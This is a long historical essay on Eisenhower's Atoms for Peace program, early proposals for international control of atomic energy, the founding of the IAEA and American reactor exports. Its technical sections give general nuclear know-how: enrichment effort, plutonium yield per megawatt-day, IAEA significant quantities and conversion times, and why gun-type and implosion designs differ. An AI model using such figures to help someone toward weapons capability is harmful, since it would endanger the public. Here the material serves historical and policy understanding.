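# Atoms for Peace and the spread of dual-use nuclear technology

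## Why reactors and bombs are hard to separate

Atoms for Peace, the American program of civilian nuclear assistance, followed President Dwight D. Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give up part of their stocks of bomb material for peaceful research and power. In little more than a decade, the United States and the Soviet Union exported research reactors to about 40 countries, according to *A Comprehensive Approach to Elimination of Highly-Enriched-Uranium From All Nuclear-Reactor Fuel Cycles* (von Hippel, 2004). These small reactors produce neutrons for science and training instead of electricity. Most of those countries never built a bomb, but India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada and the United States had helped to provide.

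Nuclear energy is a dual-use technology, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, and these share most of the industrial process, from the uranium mine onward. In March 1946, more than seven years before Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) told the State Department in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that peaceful and military atomic development were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent".

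### Fission, uranium and heavy water

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element, and atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. The number in each name is the total number of protons and neutrons.

When a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones, a process called fission. Fission releases a great deal of energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If on average exactly one neutron from each fission causes another fission, the reaction runs at a steady rate, as in a reactor. If more than one does, the reaction grows, and in a bomb it grows so fast that a large part of the energy comes out before the metal flies apart. Material that can sustain such a chain reaction is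 called fissile, and the fissile materials used in weapons are mainly uranium-235 and plutonium.

Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and rarely splits, so a chain reaction in a plain lump of natural uranium dies out. One remedy is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. The other is to slow the neutrons, since slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones. A reactor does this with a moderator, a substance whose light atoms slow neutrons that bounce off them. Ordinary water works as a moderator but absorbs some neutrons, so a reactor that uses it needs enriched fuel. Heavy water, made with deuterium (hydrogen with an extra neutron), and highly purified graphite absorb very few. A reactor that uses either can run on natural uranium, so a country with no enrichment plant can operate one.

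### The enrichment route

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are almost identical chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by mass, which differs by little more than 1%. It turns the uranium into a gas and repeatedly pumps it through porous barriers or spins it in centrifuges. Uranium with more than the natural share of uranium-235 but less than 20% is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium with 20% or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU). Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5%, and weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90%.

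A plant that enriches uranium to 4% for ordinary reactor fuel does most of the work of enriching it to 90% for bombs, and the same machines can do the rest. Natural uranium contains about 7 atoms of uranium-235 in every 1,000. If none of those are lost, a plant starting with 1,000 atoms must remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 4%, which leaves 175 atoms. It must remove only about 167 more to reach 90%. Engineers measure the effort in separative work, and by that measure the fuel stage accounts for roughly two thirds of the total.

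### The plutonium route

A uranium-238 nucleus that absorbs a neutron turns, after two radioactive decays, into plutonium-239, which is fissile. Any reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel therefore makes plutonium, whatever its purpose. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, a reprocessing plant can separate them chemically by dissolving the used fuel in acid and extracting the plutonium. Used fuel is so radioactive that operators must handle it from behind thick shielding, but the process does not require separating isotopes.

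The amount of plutonium follows from the heat. A megawatt-day is the heat that a reactor gives off when it runs at one megawatt for one day, and releasing that much takes the fission of about 1.05 grams of uranium-235. In a natural-uranium reactor, slightly less than one nucleus of uranium-238 turns into plutonium for each nucleus that splits. Hence the rule of thumb:

plutonium in grams ≈ (0.9 to 1) × heat output in megawatts × days at full power

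A 30-megawatt reactor that runs for 300 days a year produces 9,000 megawatt-days of heat and therefore about 8 to 9 kilograms of plutonium. That ratio applies to fuel that stays in the reactor briefly. Fuel in a power station stays for years and burns some of its plutonium, which lowers the yield per megawatt-day. Long irradiation also builds up plutonium-240, an isotope that emits neutrons spontaneously and complicates bomb design, so a government that wants weapons prefers to take the fuel out early.

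### How much is enough

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of material. The IAEA (2022) defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure allows for losses in manufacture, so it exceeds the minimum that physics requires. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb, assuming it has already built the workshops, tested the process and made the non-nuclear components.

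| Starting material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 in HEU | 7–10 days |
| Unused oxides and other compounds of plutonium or HEU | same | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or HEU in used reactor fuel | same | 1–3 months |
| LEU or natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 (10 tonnes if natural) | 3–12 months |

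The 30-megawatt reactor above makes about one significant quantity of plutonium a year.

Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is easier to build a bomb with than plutonium. The Hiroshima bomb held about 50 kilograms of uranium-235 and worked by firing one piece of uranium into another. As von Hippel explains, 60 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium emits only about a hundred neutrons a second, so the pieces have time to come together before a stray neutron starts the reaction. Six kilograms of even very pure plutonium emits about 100,000 a second. A plutonium bomb therefore needs implosion, in which explosives squeeze the metal together roughly ten times faster, and that is much harder to design.

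### Why the risk in some research reactors lies in the fuel

Many of the research reactors the superpowers exported came to run on HEU, often enriched to 90% or more. These reactors make very little plutonium because their fuel contains hardly any uranium-238. By von Hippel's figures, a 10-megawatt reactor running at 80% of capacity needs fresh fuel containing about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 a year. At 93% enrichment, that fuel contains only three quarters of a kilogram of uranium-238. Even if all of it became plutonium, the yield would be a tenth of a significant quantity, and in practice only a small part does. A natural-uranium reactor with the same output would make 2.6 to 2.9 kilograms of plutonium a year.

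Fuel at that enrichment is already bomb material. One core usually holds between 1 and 10 kilograms of uranium-235, less than the 15 to 25 kilograms that von Hippel gives for a first-generation implosion weapon. But operators keep spare cores on site, and used fuel accumulates in cooling ponds for decades, typically with more than half of its HEU left. As its radioactivity fades, it becomes easier to handle, and so easier to steal or process. The US Department of Energy identified 128 research reactors and associated facilities with at least 20 kilograms of HEU on site. Switching a reactor to LEU removes most of this danger, but it requires fitting more than five times as much uranium into fuel plates of the same size.

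An HEU-fuelled reactor can still make plutonium if its operators put natural uranium into it. The IAEA's example of misuse is a state that puts undeclared uranium targets into an inspected reactor, irradiates them and takes them out again. The reactor's power limits how much plutonium it can make this way. A 2-megawatt reactor running 300 days a year would need more than thirteen years to make 8 kilograms, even if it made plutonium as fast as a natural-uranium reactor of the same power.

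### What else a supplier passes on

Inspectors can count the fuel and reactors supplied as civilian assistance, but a recipient also gains trained people, equipment and information. Someone who has learned to run a research reactor knows a good deal of reactor physics and how to work with radioactive material, and a chemist who separates medical isotopes from irradiated targets uses skills close to those needed for reprocessing. The equipment includes hot cells, which are shielded rooms where technicians handle radioactive samples by remote control. The information includes published reports about which methods work.

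American planners in 1946 gave only one estimate in numbers of how much information alone speeds up a bomb program, and it concerned a limited disclosure, enough for other governments to judge a plan for international control. The State Department committee that forwarded the report by Barnard and colleagues estimated that this disclosure might save as much as a year for a country able to build atomic weapons within five years. The committee expected no appreciable effect for a country on a slower schedule. These estimates were the judgment of informed officials and were not based on actual cases. They also exclude the hands-on know-how that training conveys.

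Organisation and political cover are harder still to measure. A civilian program gives a country an atomic energy agency with a budget, a staff and foreign contacts. It also gives advocates of nuclear work something to show their government. According to the Arms Control Association's retrospective *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, the liberal export policies of the 1950s sharply cut the cost of serious nuclear research for dozens of countries and helped enthusiasts persuade national leaders that reactors, and even enrichment and reprocessing plants, were feasible. A program's declared peaceful purpose provides political cover because it gives the government an innocent explanation for buying uranium, building a reactor or sending its physicists abroad. Barnard and colleagues made this point about mines, writing that it is far easier to notice an operation that should not exist at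 all than to tell whether a lawful one has an unlawful purpose.

These gains are not enough to build a bomb without fissile material, but they remain after any agreement ends. A supplier can ask for used fuel back, but the recipient's engineers keep what they have learned.

### American policy before 1953

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report is named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board of consultants that wrote it. The board included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The consultants first looked for an inspection system that would let nations develop atomic energy while promising not to build bombs, but they gave up on the idea. They cited an estimate that one large enrichment plant under national control would need 300 inspectors, who would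 have to check individuals as well as instruments and accounts, and they doubted that able people would take such dreary work. But their main objection was political. As long as rival nations ran plants that could be turned to weapons, each would suspect the others, and the suspicion would push them towards secret programs.

So Barnard and colleagues proposed to take the dangerous activities out of national hands. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or control the world's uranium and thorium and run every enrichment plant and every reactor that made plutonium. Any country that opened its own uranium mine would be in violation, and nobody would have to prove what the uranium was for. Nations would keep the activities the consultants thought safe, including small research reactors and, with some supervision, certain power reactors.

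The idea that these reactors were safe rested on "denaturing", which means mixing bomb material with something that makes it unusable in explosives but leaves it usable as fuel. The claim drew questions at once, and by 9 April General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, had convened a group of its leading scientists to examine it, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Denaturing does work for uranium-235, which can be diluted with uranium-238, and the line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium rests on the same principle. Plutonium has no practical equivalent, and the IAEA treats it as directly usable in explosives unless at least 80% of it is the rare isotope plutonium-238.

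In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative, took a modified version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to the United Nations. According to the Arms Control Association, the Baruch Plan added penalties for violations that no major power could veto. It also let the United States keep its bombs, nine at the time, until the control system was working reliably. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, saw the plan as an attempt to freeze the American lead and open the Soviet economy to foreign inspectors. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the American weapons destroyed first. The talks had failed by the end of the year. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about later technologies such as AI, considers the failure overdetermined because the two governments had conflicting interests around the world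 and the American administration had lost hope in the scheme by the middle of 1946.

In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and classified the entire nuclear program. Its rules effectively banned releasing sensitive data, on both industrial uses and weapons, and exporting nuclear material and technology. The United States also tried to buy up the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in August 1949, and Britain had one by 1952. Both had large scientific establishments, and Britain had taken part in the wartime American project, so their success does not show that these measures would have failed against a country starting from nothing.

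### Inspection after all

Civilian nuclear trade came to rely on safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA checks that a state is keeping its promises about nuclear material and equipment. The consultants of 1946 had refused to trust such checks on their own. Safeguards deter diversion through the risk of early detection, but the IAEA says they cannot give absolute assurance.

The IAEA grew out of Eisenhower's proposal and was founded in 1957, with its headquarters in Vienna. Its statute directs it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that the help it provides or supervises serves no military purpose.

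The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and all other members promise never to acquire one. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties agree to exchange equipment, materials and information for it as fully as possible.

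The treaty also widened inspections by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept full-scope safeguards, which apply to all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Before that, an agreement usually covered only the items it named, such as one imported reactor and its fuel, so a government could lawfully build a second, uninspected plant nearby with the people it had trained at the first. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* confirms that they still had the older, item-by-item agreements in 2024.

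## Eisenhower's 1953 proposal and its motives

In April 1952 the Truman administration appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer. The panel reported in January 1953, the month Eisenhower took office. Its members worried less about new nuclear powers than about how many bombs the Soviet Union would soon have. In 1950 the National Security Council (NSC), the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, had assumed that Moscow would attack once it could destroy the hundred largest American cities. The NSC expected half of the Soviet bombers to get through, so it estimated that Moscow would need 200 bombs and would have them by mid-1954. The panel thought the number needed was higher and much less certain, perhaps 600 at the low end, and that the Soviet Union might have that many within a few years.

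NuclearPolicy101's lecture notes, *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), quote the panel's proposal that both sides cut their stockpiles and bomber fleets until neither had to fear being knocked out by a sudden attack. The panel warned that Moscow would probably reject any scheme with intrusive inspection, as it had rejected the Baruch Plan. It also wanted the next president to tell the public far more about the arms race. Oppenheimer made part of this case publicly in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (July 1953) and stressed how hard it was to negotiate with a secretive and hostile government.

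### From Operation Candor to the United Nations

Eisenhower took the advice about openness and ordered a series of speeches on the nuclear facts, under the code name Operation Candor. C. D. Jackson, his adviser on psychological warfare and a former publisher of *Fortune*, ran the project with help from Lewis Strauss, Eisenhower's choice to head the Atomic Energy Commission. Eisenhower called in general terms for international control of atomic energy in a first speech, "The Chance for Peace", on 16 April 1953. Many later drafts warned of the dangers ahead, but Jackson and others found them too grim, and Eisenhower never delivered them.

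In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 400 kilotons, roughly twenty times as powerful as its first. Sokolski (2024), in *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace*, argues that the test prompted the whole program, and the timing fits. Jackson (1955), in *C. D. Jackson Explains the Origins and Development*, told a journalist that the idea of an international pool of atomic material was Eisenhower's own and came from a memorandum to Strauss that month.

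Strauss (1953) replied on 17 September, in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, that the idea deserved more study but was impractical for the time being, because the United States government knew too little about Soviet stocks and production. He thought the agency could protect the pool from theft by dissolving the material in so much liquid that a thief would need a supertanker to carry off enough for one bomb.

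Operation Candor was still in the news on 21 September, the date of a *Washington Post* clipping in the Eisenhower Library headlined "Eisenhower Pushes Operation Candor". Over the autumn the drafters combined the two projects so that Eisenhower could describe the danger and then propose a response. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Chronology of the "Atoms for Peace" Project* (1954), Strauss, Jackson, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and the president were all involved, and they argued about how to present the proposal. They had reached a fifth draft by 28 November. In early December Eisenhower met the British and French leaders in Bermuda, and they saw the text before he delivered it in New York on 8 December.

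In the first half of the speech, Eisenhower told the United Nations much of what the American public had been promised under Candor. He said the United States had set off 42 test explosions since 1945 and that its stockpile had many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. He warned that knowledge of nuclear weapons would eventually reach other nations, "possibly all others", and that even a large lead in weapons could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack.

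### How the bank would have worked

The proposal takes up only a few paragraphs of *Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" Speech* (1953). The governments "principally involved", which had to include the Soviet Union, would begin at once to contribute natural uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international atomic energy agency under the United Nations, and would keep contributing. Eisenhower left the ratios of contributions to private talks and expected the first contributions to be small.

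The agency Eisenhower proposed would store and guard nuclear material in what he called a bank. It would allocate the material for agriculture, medicine and other peaceful uses, above all for generating electricity in regions short of power. Eisenhower did not say which countries could draw on the bank, who would choose between their requests, or what a borrower would have to do with its used fuel. On 19 March 1954, Dulles gave the Soviet ambassador an outline with a few more details. Under this outline, the agency would have its own stores, laboratories to check incoming material and, if necessary, plants for making fuel and processing it chemically.

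The plan appealed to Washington because it did not require inspecting the Soviet Union. The agency needed to see only the material delivered to it. Eisenhower called this the plan's great virtue, since it avoided the suspicion that a worldwide inspection system would arouse. His staff came to call it "Baruch by the backdoor".

Equal contributions would also have favoured the side with more material. Suppose the United States has a stock A of fissile material, the Soviet Union has a smaller stock B, and each gives up x. The ratio of the American stock to the Soviet one then rises from A/B to (A − x)/(B − x).

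| Contribution | American stock | Soviet stock | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 |
| 40 each | 960 | 60 | 16 to 1 |
| 120 American, 40 Soviet | 880 | 60 | about 15 to 1 |
| 40% of each stock | 600 | 60 | 10 to 1 |

The United States could have given three times as much as the Soviet Union, looked generous and still increased its lead. The Soviet stock would also have fallen by 40%, which mattered more to planners who feared a knockout blow.

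All of this depends on large contributions, and Eisenhower had said that the first ones would be small. New production could also offset them, since a Soviet industry that made 50 bombs' worth a year would replace a contribution of 40 in less than ten months, and the speech did not oblige anyone to stop production. Strauss also pointed out that hydrogen bombs get far more explosive power out of the same fissile material, so if the Soviet Union mastered them, the bank would not delay the danger for long.

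### The Soviet reply

Moscow answered within weeks by shifting the discussion to disarmament in general. At the end of December 1953, Jackson wrote to Eisenhower that his staff had anticipated exactly this line (*The Special Assistant to the President (Jackson) to the President*). The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), a confidential account for American officials, covers the exchange of notes that followed. On 19 January 1954 the Soviet government agreed to talks on condition that every second meeting dealt with a ban on using nuclear weapons. Eleven days later, in Berlin, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov handed Dulles a draft pledge to renounce their use unconditionally, to be signed by five powers, including communist China.

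U.S. officials would not accept such a pledge because they thought it might tempt an aggressor to attack in the hope that the ban would prevent a nuclear response. Frank Nash of the Defense Department had also argued in December that giving up atomic weapons alone would leave the United States inferior in conventional arms and manpower.

On 27 April 1954, in Geneva, Molotov gave Dulles a memorandum raising a different kind of objection. The Soviet government argued that the amounts states might give the bank were too small to reduce the material going into weapons, and that the scheme might lull the world into thinking that something had been done. It added that generating electricity from atomic energy on an industrial scale also produces weapon material, so spreading peaceful uses would increase the total amount of weapon material.

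Molotov was right that power reactors could produce material for bombs, and the American consultants of 1946 had based their plan on the same fact. Even a small power plant running on natural uranium could make enough plutonium for about three bombs a year.

The United States replied in notes of May and July that the bank had never been meant to control weapons, that some peaceful uses involved no weapon-grade material, and that safeguards could be devised against diversion from power reactors. No such safeguards existed yet. Eisenhower and Strauss had worked out how to protect the material in the bank, but according to NuclearPolicy101 they had given no thought to the plutonium that borrowers would make with it. A State Department study under Robert Bowie, the head of policy planning, later recommended that the agency itself run multinational fuel centres so that developing countries would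 not need to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. At the time, the agency did not yet exist, and only four countries knew how to do either.

The Soviet position then softened. In November 1954 Moscow agreed that talks on peaceful uses need not wait for a ban on nuclear weapons. In July 1955 it offered the future agency 50 kilograms of fissile material, enough for two significant quantities if it was uranium-235 and about six if it was plutonium. In the same note, it said it was already helping several countries start peaceful programs, so Molotov's objection had not stopped his government from exporting the technology.

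### From the bank to the IAEA

The Americans had meanwhile scaled back the bank themselves. In the summer of 1954 they decided to go ahead without Moscow if necessary, and they negotiated a statute with Britain, Canada, France and the main uranium producers outside the Soviet bloc (Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal). Their revised outline made the agency more of a broker than a holder of material, while a British draft treated it mainly as a clearing house for information. The resulting text allowed for both storage and brokerage, and mentioned inspection only in broad terms. By then Congress had amended the Atomic Energy Act to let American companies export directly to other countries, which left much less for a bank to do.

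On 22 August 1955 the eight negotiating states sent their draft to the 84 members of the United Nations and its specialised agencies. They had spent more time on who would run the agency than on any other question. They gave up on votes weighted by contribution because nobody could value the contributions, and on permanent seats because all eight wanted one. When the General Assembly met that autumn, many governments complained that they had had too little say. The Soviet Union proposed a meeting of experts, and according to the State Department account, the United States quickly issued its own invitations to keep the Soviets from taking the initiative. Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union joined the negotiating group.

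By 1955 the American and Soviet governments were closer on inspection than their public quarrel suggested. In September 1954 Dulles had praised the plan for not needing "an elaborate surveillance". A year later, after a week of technical talks in Geneva, the Soviet government asked for an agency that would keep custody of its own material and employ inspectors, with due regard for sovereignty. American officials were drafting stricter controls of their own.

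In 1956 the American negotiator, James Wadsworth, made the strictest proposal, that countries receiving help with power reactors hand over their used fuel, including its plutonium, to the agency for safekeeping. India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries objected, the talks stalled, and Washington told him to give way. NuclearPolicy101 gives three reasons: Eisenhower wanted the agency to exist, economical nuclear power seemed at least a decade off, and the administration still feared a crippling Soviet nuclear attack more than the spread of bombs to new countries.

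The IAEA, which opened in 1957, had the right to receive and distribute fissile material, but it never became the fissile material bank that Eisenhower had proposed in his speech. Suppliers mostly provided reactors and fuel directly to recipients under bilateral agreements. In hearings in 1957 and 1958, Congress learned that the agency's inspectors would probably detect a diversion only after it had happened, and that as much as 10% of the output of fuel plants could go unaccounted for even under strict inspection.

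### Motives

Historians have disputed for decades whether Eisenhower meant his proposal as arms control. Richard Hewlett and Jack Holl, in their official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, are among those more inclined to take his stated hopes as sincere. Drogan (2011), in *Atoms for Peace, US foreign policy and the globalization of nuclear technology*, argues that he did not intend it as a disarmament measure, and that the program served to quiet fears of the bomb, help American business, support development abroad and strengthen ties with old and new allies.

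In its notes to Moscow, the United States repeatedly denied that the proposal was a disarmament plan, which supports Drogan's view. But one of the four aims Eisenhower listed in the speech was to "begin to diminish the potential destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles", and Dulles told Congress in 1956 that the program would help keep the Soviet Union from acquiring a stockpile large enough for a devastating attack. Eisenhower had doubts about going further. In a memorandum to Jackson of 31 December 1953 (Eisenhower 1953, *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy*), he called total disarmament largely unrealistic because Moscow would never accept the inspection it required, and wondered what would become of the American position if atomic weapons disappeared.

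These documents fit a narrow kind of arms control that would cap Soviet stocks and preserve the American lead. Eisenhower returned to the idea in 1960, when he proposed that both sides stop making fissile material. According to the National Security Archive, he and his secretary of state argued that a halt would preserve the American nuclear edge. Drogan's claim is strongest for the bilateral agreements, which were her subject, but it is too strong for the bank as Eisenhower conceived it in the autumn of 1953.

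The evidence for psychological warfare as a motive is the most plentiful. Jackson's memorandum of late December 1953 suggests a half-hour television talk, a non-American diplomat to promote the proposal at the United Nations, a planned leak about a task force already at work, and articles by "the best available intellectual" in each country. He thought a power reactor in Berlin, which a Soviet blockade could cut off from fuel, would have an "absolutely electrifying" effect. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Operations Coordinating Board Develops a Strategy to Promote Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace* (1954) summarises a plan from the following February that enlisted broadcasters, schools, churches, labour groups and farm leaders. But Jackson's job was to write such papers, so their number is a poor guide to how much propaganda mattered to the president. The February plan also called for practical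 work, including an international science school and wider supplies of radioisotopes, because its drafters thought publicity without results would convince no one.

Some officials valued offers they expected Moscow to refuse. In *Memorandum by the Consultant to the Secretary of State*, Smith suggested to Strauss that the United States and the Soviet Union visit each other's atomic plants, and added that a Soviet rejection would expose Moscow's disarmament proposals as a manoeuvre. The proposed bank of nuclear material had the same advantage. If the Soviet Union joined, it would give up material, and if it refused, it would look bad to countries that wanted reactors.

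Allied opinion mattered too, and the idea of pairing weapons announcements with reassurance predated Eisenhower's presidency. *Memorandum for the National Security Council* (Murray, 1952), a draft by a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed announcing the first hydrogen bomb test together with assurances of peaceful intent and a new offer of talks. A year later, Jackson wanted one of his follow-up speeches to be aimed at Western Europe and preferably given by the French ambassador to the United Nations. According to the State Department's history, Eisenhower's speech countered the considerable success of the Soviet campaign to ban nuclear weapons.

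Peter Lavoy, in his retrospective for the Arms Control Association, argues that Eisenhower abandoned secrecy largely because the Soviet Union would soon be able to offer reactors itself and win a propaganda victory in developing countries. The clearest documentary evidence for this is a 1955 National Security Council policy, quoted in *Twenty-First-Century US Nuclear Power* (2020), which directed officials to use American leadership to forestall Soviet efforts to attract "the allegiance of the uncommitted peoples of the world". The policy explains the export drive well, but it came fifteen months after the speech, so it is weaker evidence of what Eisenhower had in mind in August 1953. John Krige points out that the program was also a source of intelligence. At the 1955 Geneva conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, where by the IAEA's count 38 governments submitted 1,067 papers, American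 scientists could see how far their Soviet counterparts had come.

The harshest reading of Atoms for Peace is that it served as cover for a nuclear build-up. Kenneth Osgood, in *Total Cold War* (2006), and Ira Chernus, in *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace* (2002), both make a similar argument, that the talk of peace helped the public and the allies to live with a growing arsenal. In October 1953, while drafters were working on the proposal, Eisenhower approved the "New Look" strategy, which relied on nuclear weapons to deter Soviet attack and save money on conventional forces. By Lavoy's figures, the stockpile grew from 1,005 weapons to more than 20,000 during Eisenhower's eight years in office. Jackson's letter to Eisenhower of December 1953 is the best evidence that the two policies were meant to be compatible. Jackson wrote that he had assured a meeting of officials that the president had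 never thought of letting talks with Moscow interfere with "the planned build-up of our military atomic situation".

That proves the bank was not supposed to slow the American program, but not that the purpose was to hide it. "Cover" is also an odd word for a speech in which Eisenhower boasted about the size of the stockpile. Osgood and Chernus make a stronger case when they say the proposal made the build-up easier to accept.

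All these papers give little attention to the possibility that a recipient might build its own bomb, although Eisenhower had warned in the speech that the knowledge would spread. Isidor Rabi, the physicist who had led the American team at the safeguards talks in Geneva, was one of the few who spelled out this possibility. In September 1955 he told Gerard Smith, Dulles's adviser on atomic affairs, that without effective international controls even a country like India "would go into the weapons business" once it produced plutonium.

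## American reactors, fuel and training sent abroad, 1954–1970

By the time Rabi warned Smith about India, the United States was already signing the agreements that took the place of Eisenhower's bank. Their legal basis was the Atomic Energy Act of August 1954, which ended much of the secrecy Congress had imposed in 1946. The act allowed private companies to own reactors and sell them abroad, but only to countries whose governments had signed an agreement for cooperation with Washington. Section 123 specified what each agreement had to contain, so Americans also call them 123 agreements.

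Under section 123, the foreign government had to guarantee that it would keep the material secure, would not pass it on without permission, and would not use it for atomic weapons, for research on them or for any other military purpose. The president then had to declare in writing that the agreement posed no unreasonable risk to American security. The text next went to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear affairs for both houses of Congress, for a 30-day review. The committee did not have to approve the agreement, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) depended on it for legislation and money and took its objections seriously.

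In March 1955 Eisenhower approved NSC 5507/2, a policy paper under which officials were to compete with Moscow for the uncommitted countries, protect American access to foreign uranium, and prevent recipients from diverting fissile material to military use. On 11 June he offered friendly countries half the cost of a research reactor. The AEC normally contributed $350,000 and paid only when the reactor was finished, so a recipient had to find the rest of the money first.

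Until 1964 only the government could own enriched uranium in the United States, and the Atomic Energy Commission leased research-reactor fuel to other countries. The recipient paid for the use of the uranium and for whatever its reactor consumed. The rest still belonged to the commission, so the recipient had to send the used fuel back.

The United States negotiated separate agreements for research reactors and power reactors. Research reactors produce at most about 20 megawatts, against about 3,000 for an average commercial power reactor, according to *The nuclear nation and the German question*, a study of American nuclear dealings with West Germany. The standard research agreement of 1955 limited a country to 6 kilograms of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to no more than 20%. That is less than a tenth of the IAEA's current "significant quantity" for low-enriched uranium. A large power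 reactor makes more than 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, so the broader agreements that Washington began to sign in 1956 gave American inspectors much wider rights.

The AEC was in no hurry to export power reactors. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator since 1975, Strauss resisted calls from Congress and the administration for a small power reactor to sell abroad. He feared that one might "blow up and kill thousands of people" because its operators had too little training. West Berlin therefore got a small research reactor instead of the power reactor Jackson had proposed. West Germany signed an agreement on the city's behalf in June 1957, and the 50-kilowatt reactor started up in 1958.

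### Turkey's reactor

Turkey signed the first research agreement in June 1955. It ordered a one-megawatt reactor from an American company and built it near Istanbul. The reactor was a swimming-pool type, with its core in an open tank of water that cooled it, slowed the neutrons and shielded the people above. The AEC paid a grant toward the cost and supplied the fuel. The reactor first ran in January 1962.

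At first the Turkish scientists made little use of their reactor. In 1962 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island began helping them plan experiments, under what the AEC called a sister-laboratory arrangement. By 1965 the Turkish scientists were using radioisotopes in farm research and to measure how fast road surfaces wore. That year Senator Albert Gore, father of the later vice president, chaired hearings on the agreements and asked whether such a laboratory was of any use to a country like Turkey (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *International Agreements for Cooperation*, 1965). Myron Kratzer, who ran the AEC's international division, replied that Turkey had a small group of very able scientists who had lacked equipment, and that with a reactor they could do good work at home and were less likely to emigrate.

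Gore gave a harsher account in a speech that June. He said that reactors in some developing countries had run for a short time and then shut down entirely. He suspected that politics had too often decided who got one, and that once a country had a reactor, the State Department and the AEC found it hard to refuse its neighbours. Gore thought the program worthwhile on the whole, so his criticism carries more weight than an opponent's would. Kratzer was defending his own division, though his colleague John Palfrey, an AEC commissioner, admitted that some countries for a time had not known what to do with their reactors.

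By 1965 the Turkish agreement was also about to expire. The AEC would renew it only if Turkey let IAEA inspectors take over from American ones. Washington allowed one more year for the Turkish parliament to decide, and said in writing that it would not extend the agreement again without IAEA inspection. If the agreement lapsed, Turkey would have to return the fuel.

### How much the program sent

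American technical teams had visited 58 countries by 1957, and according to the NRC, 33 nations signed agreements in those early years. Gore counted 37 in force in 1965, so most of the signing happened at the start. Keeley (2024), in *A List of Bilateral Civilian Interstate Nuclear Cooperation Agreements*, catalogues 4,844 nuclear agreements worldwide and warns that an agreement does not prove that any work took place under it.

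The figures in Gore's speech give a better idea of what crossed the border:

| Type of help | Total by the end of 1964 or mid-1965 |
| --- | --- |
| Power reactors exported and able to run | 5 |
| Research and test reactors built, under construction or planned | 55 |
| Reactor grants promised | 26 countries |
| Reactor grants paid | $7.5 million |
| Equipment given directly | $2.5 million |
| Equipment given through the IAEA since 1962 | $0.56 million |
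| Nuclear material sold or leased | $117.5 million |

The material was worth more than ten times as much as all the grants together. Most of the reactors sent to developing countries were too small to make much plutonium. The following table gives a generous upper limit on plutonium production for four of them. It assumes 300 days at full power and one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, as if they ran on natural uranium, which none of them did.

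| Recipient | Heat output | Upper limit of plutonium a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | 0.1 MW | 0.03 kg |
| Indonesia | 0.25 MW | 0.08 kg |
| Turkey | 1 MW | 0.3 kg |
| Israel (Nahal Soreq) | 5 MW | 1.5 kg |

Even under these assumptions, the Israeli reactor would have needed more than five years to make 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount defined as a significant quantity, and the Indonesian reactor would have needed more than a century.

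### Training and the Geneva conference

In March 1955 Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, opened an International School of Nuclear Science and Engineering. Its first class had about 40 students, most of them foreign, who studied reactor physics and engineering and worked with laboratory equipment. The government's Puerto Rico Nuclear Center trained students from Latin America. The NRC says that hundreds of foreign students had taken AEC-sponsored courses at the national laboratories by 1962, when the most generous funding ended. That year the AEC began to take foreign engineers for on-the-job training. The AEC liked the arrangement because it cost little, recipients valued it, and it rewarded countries that accepted inspection.

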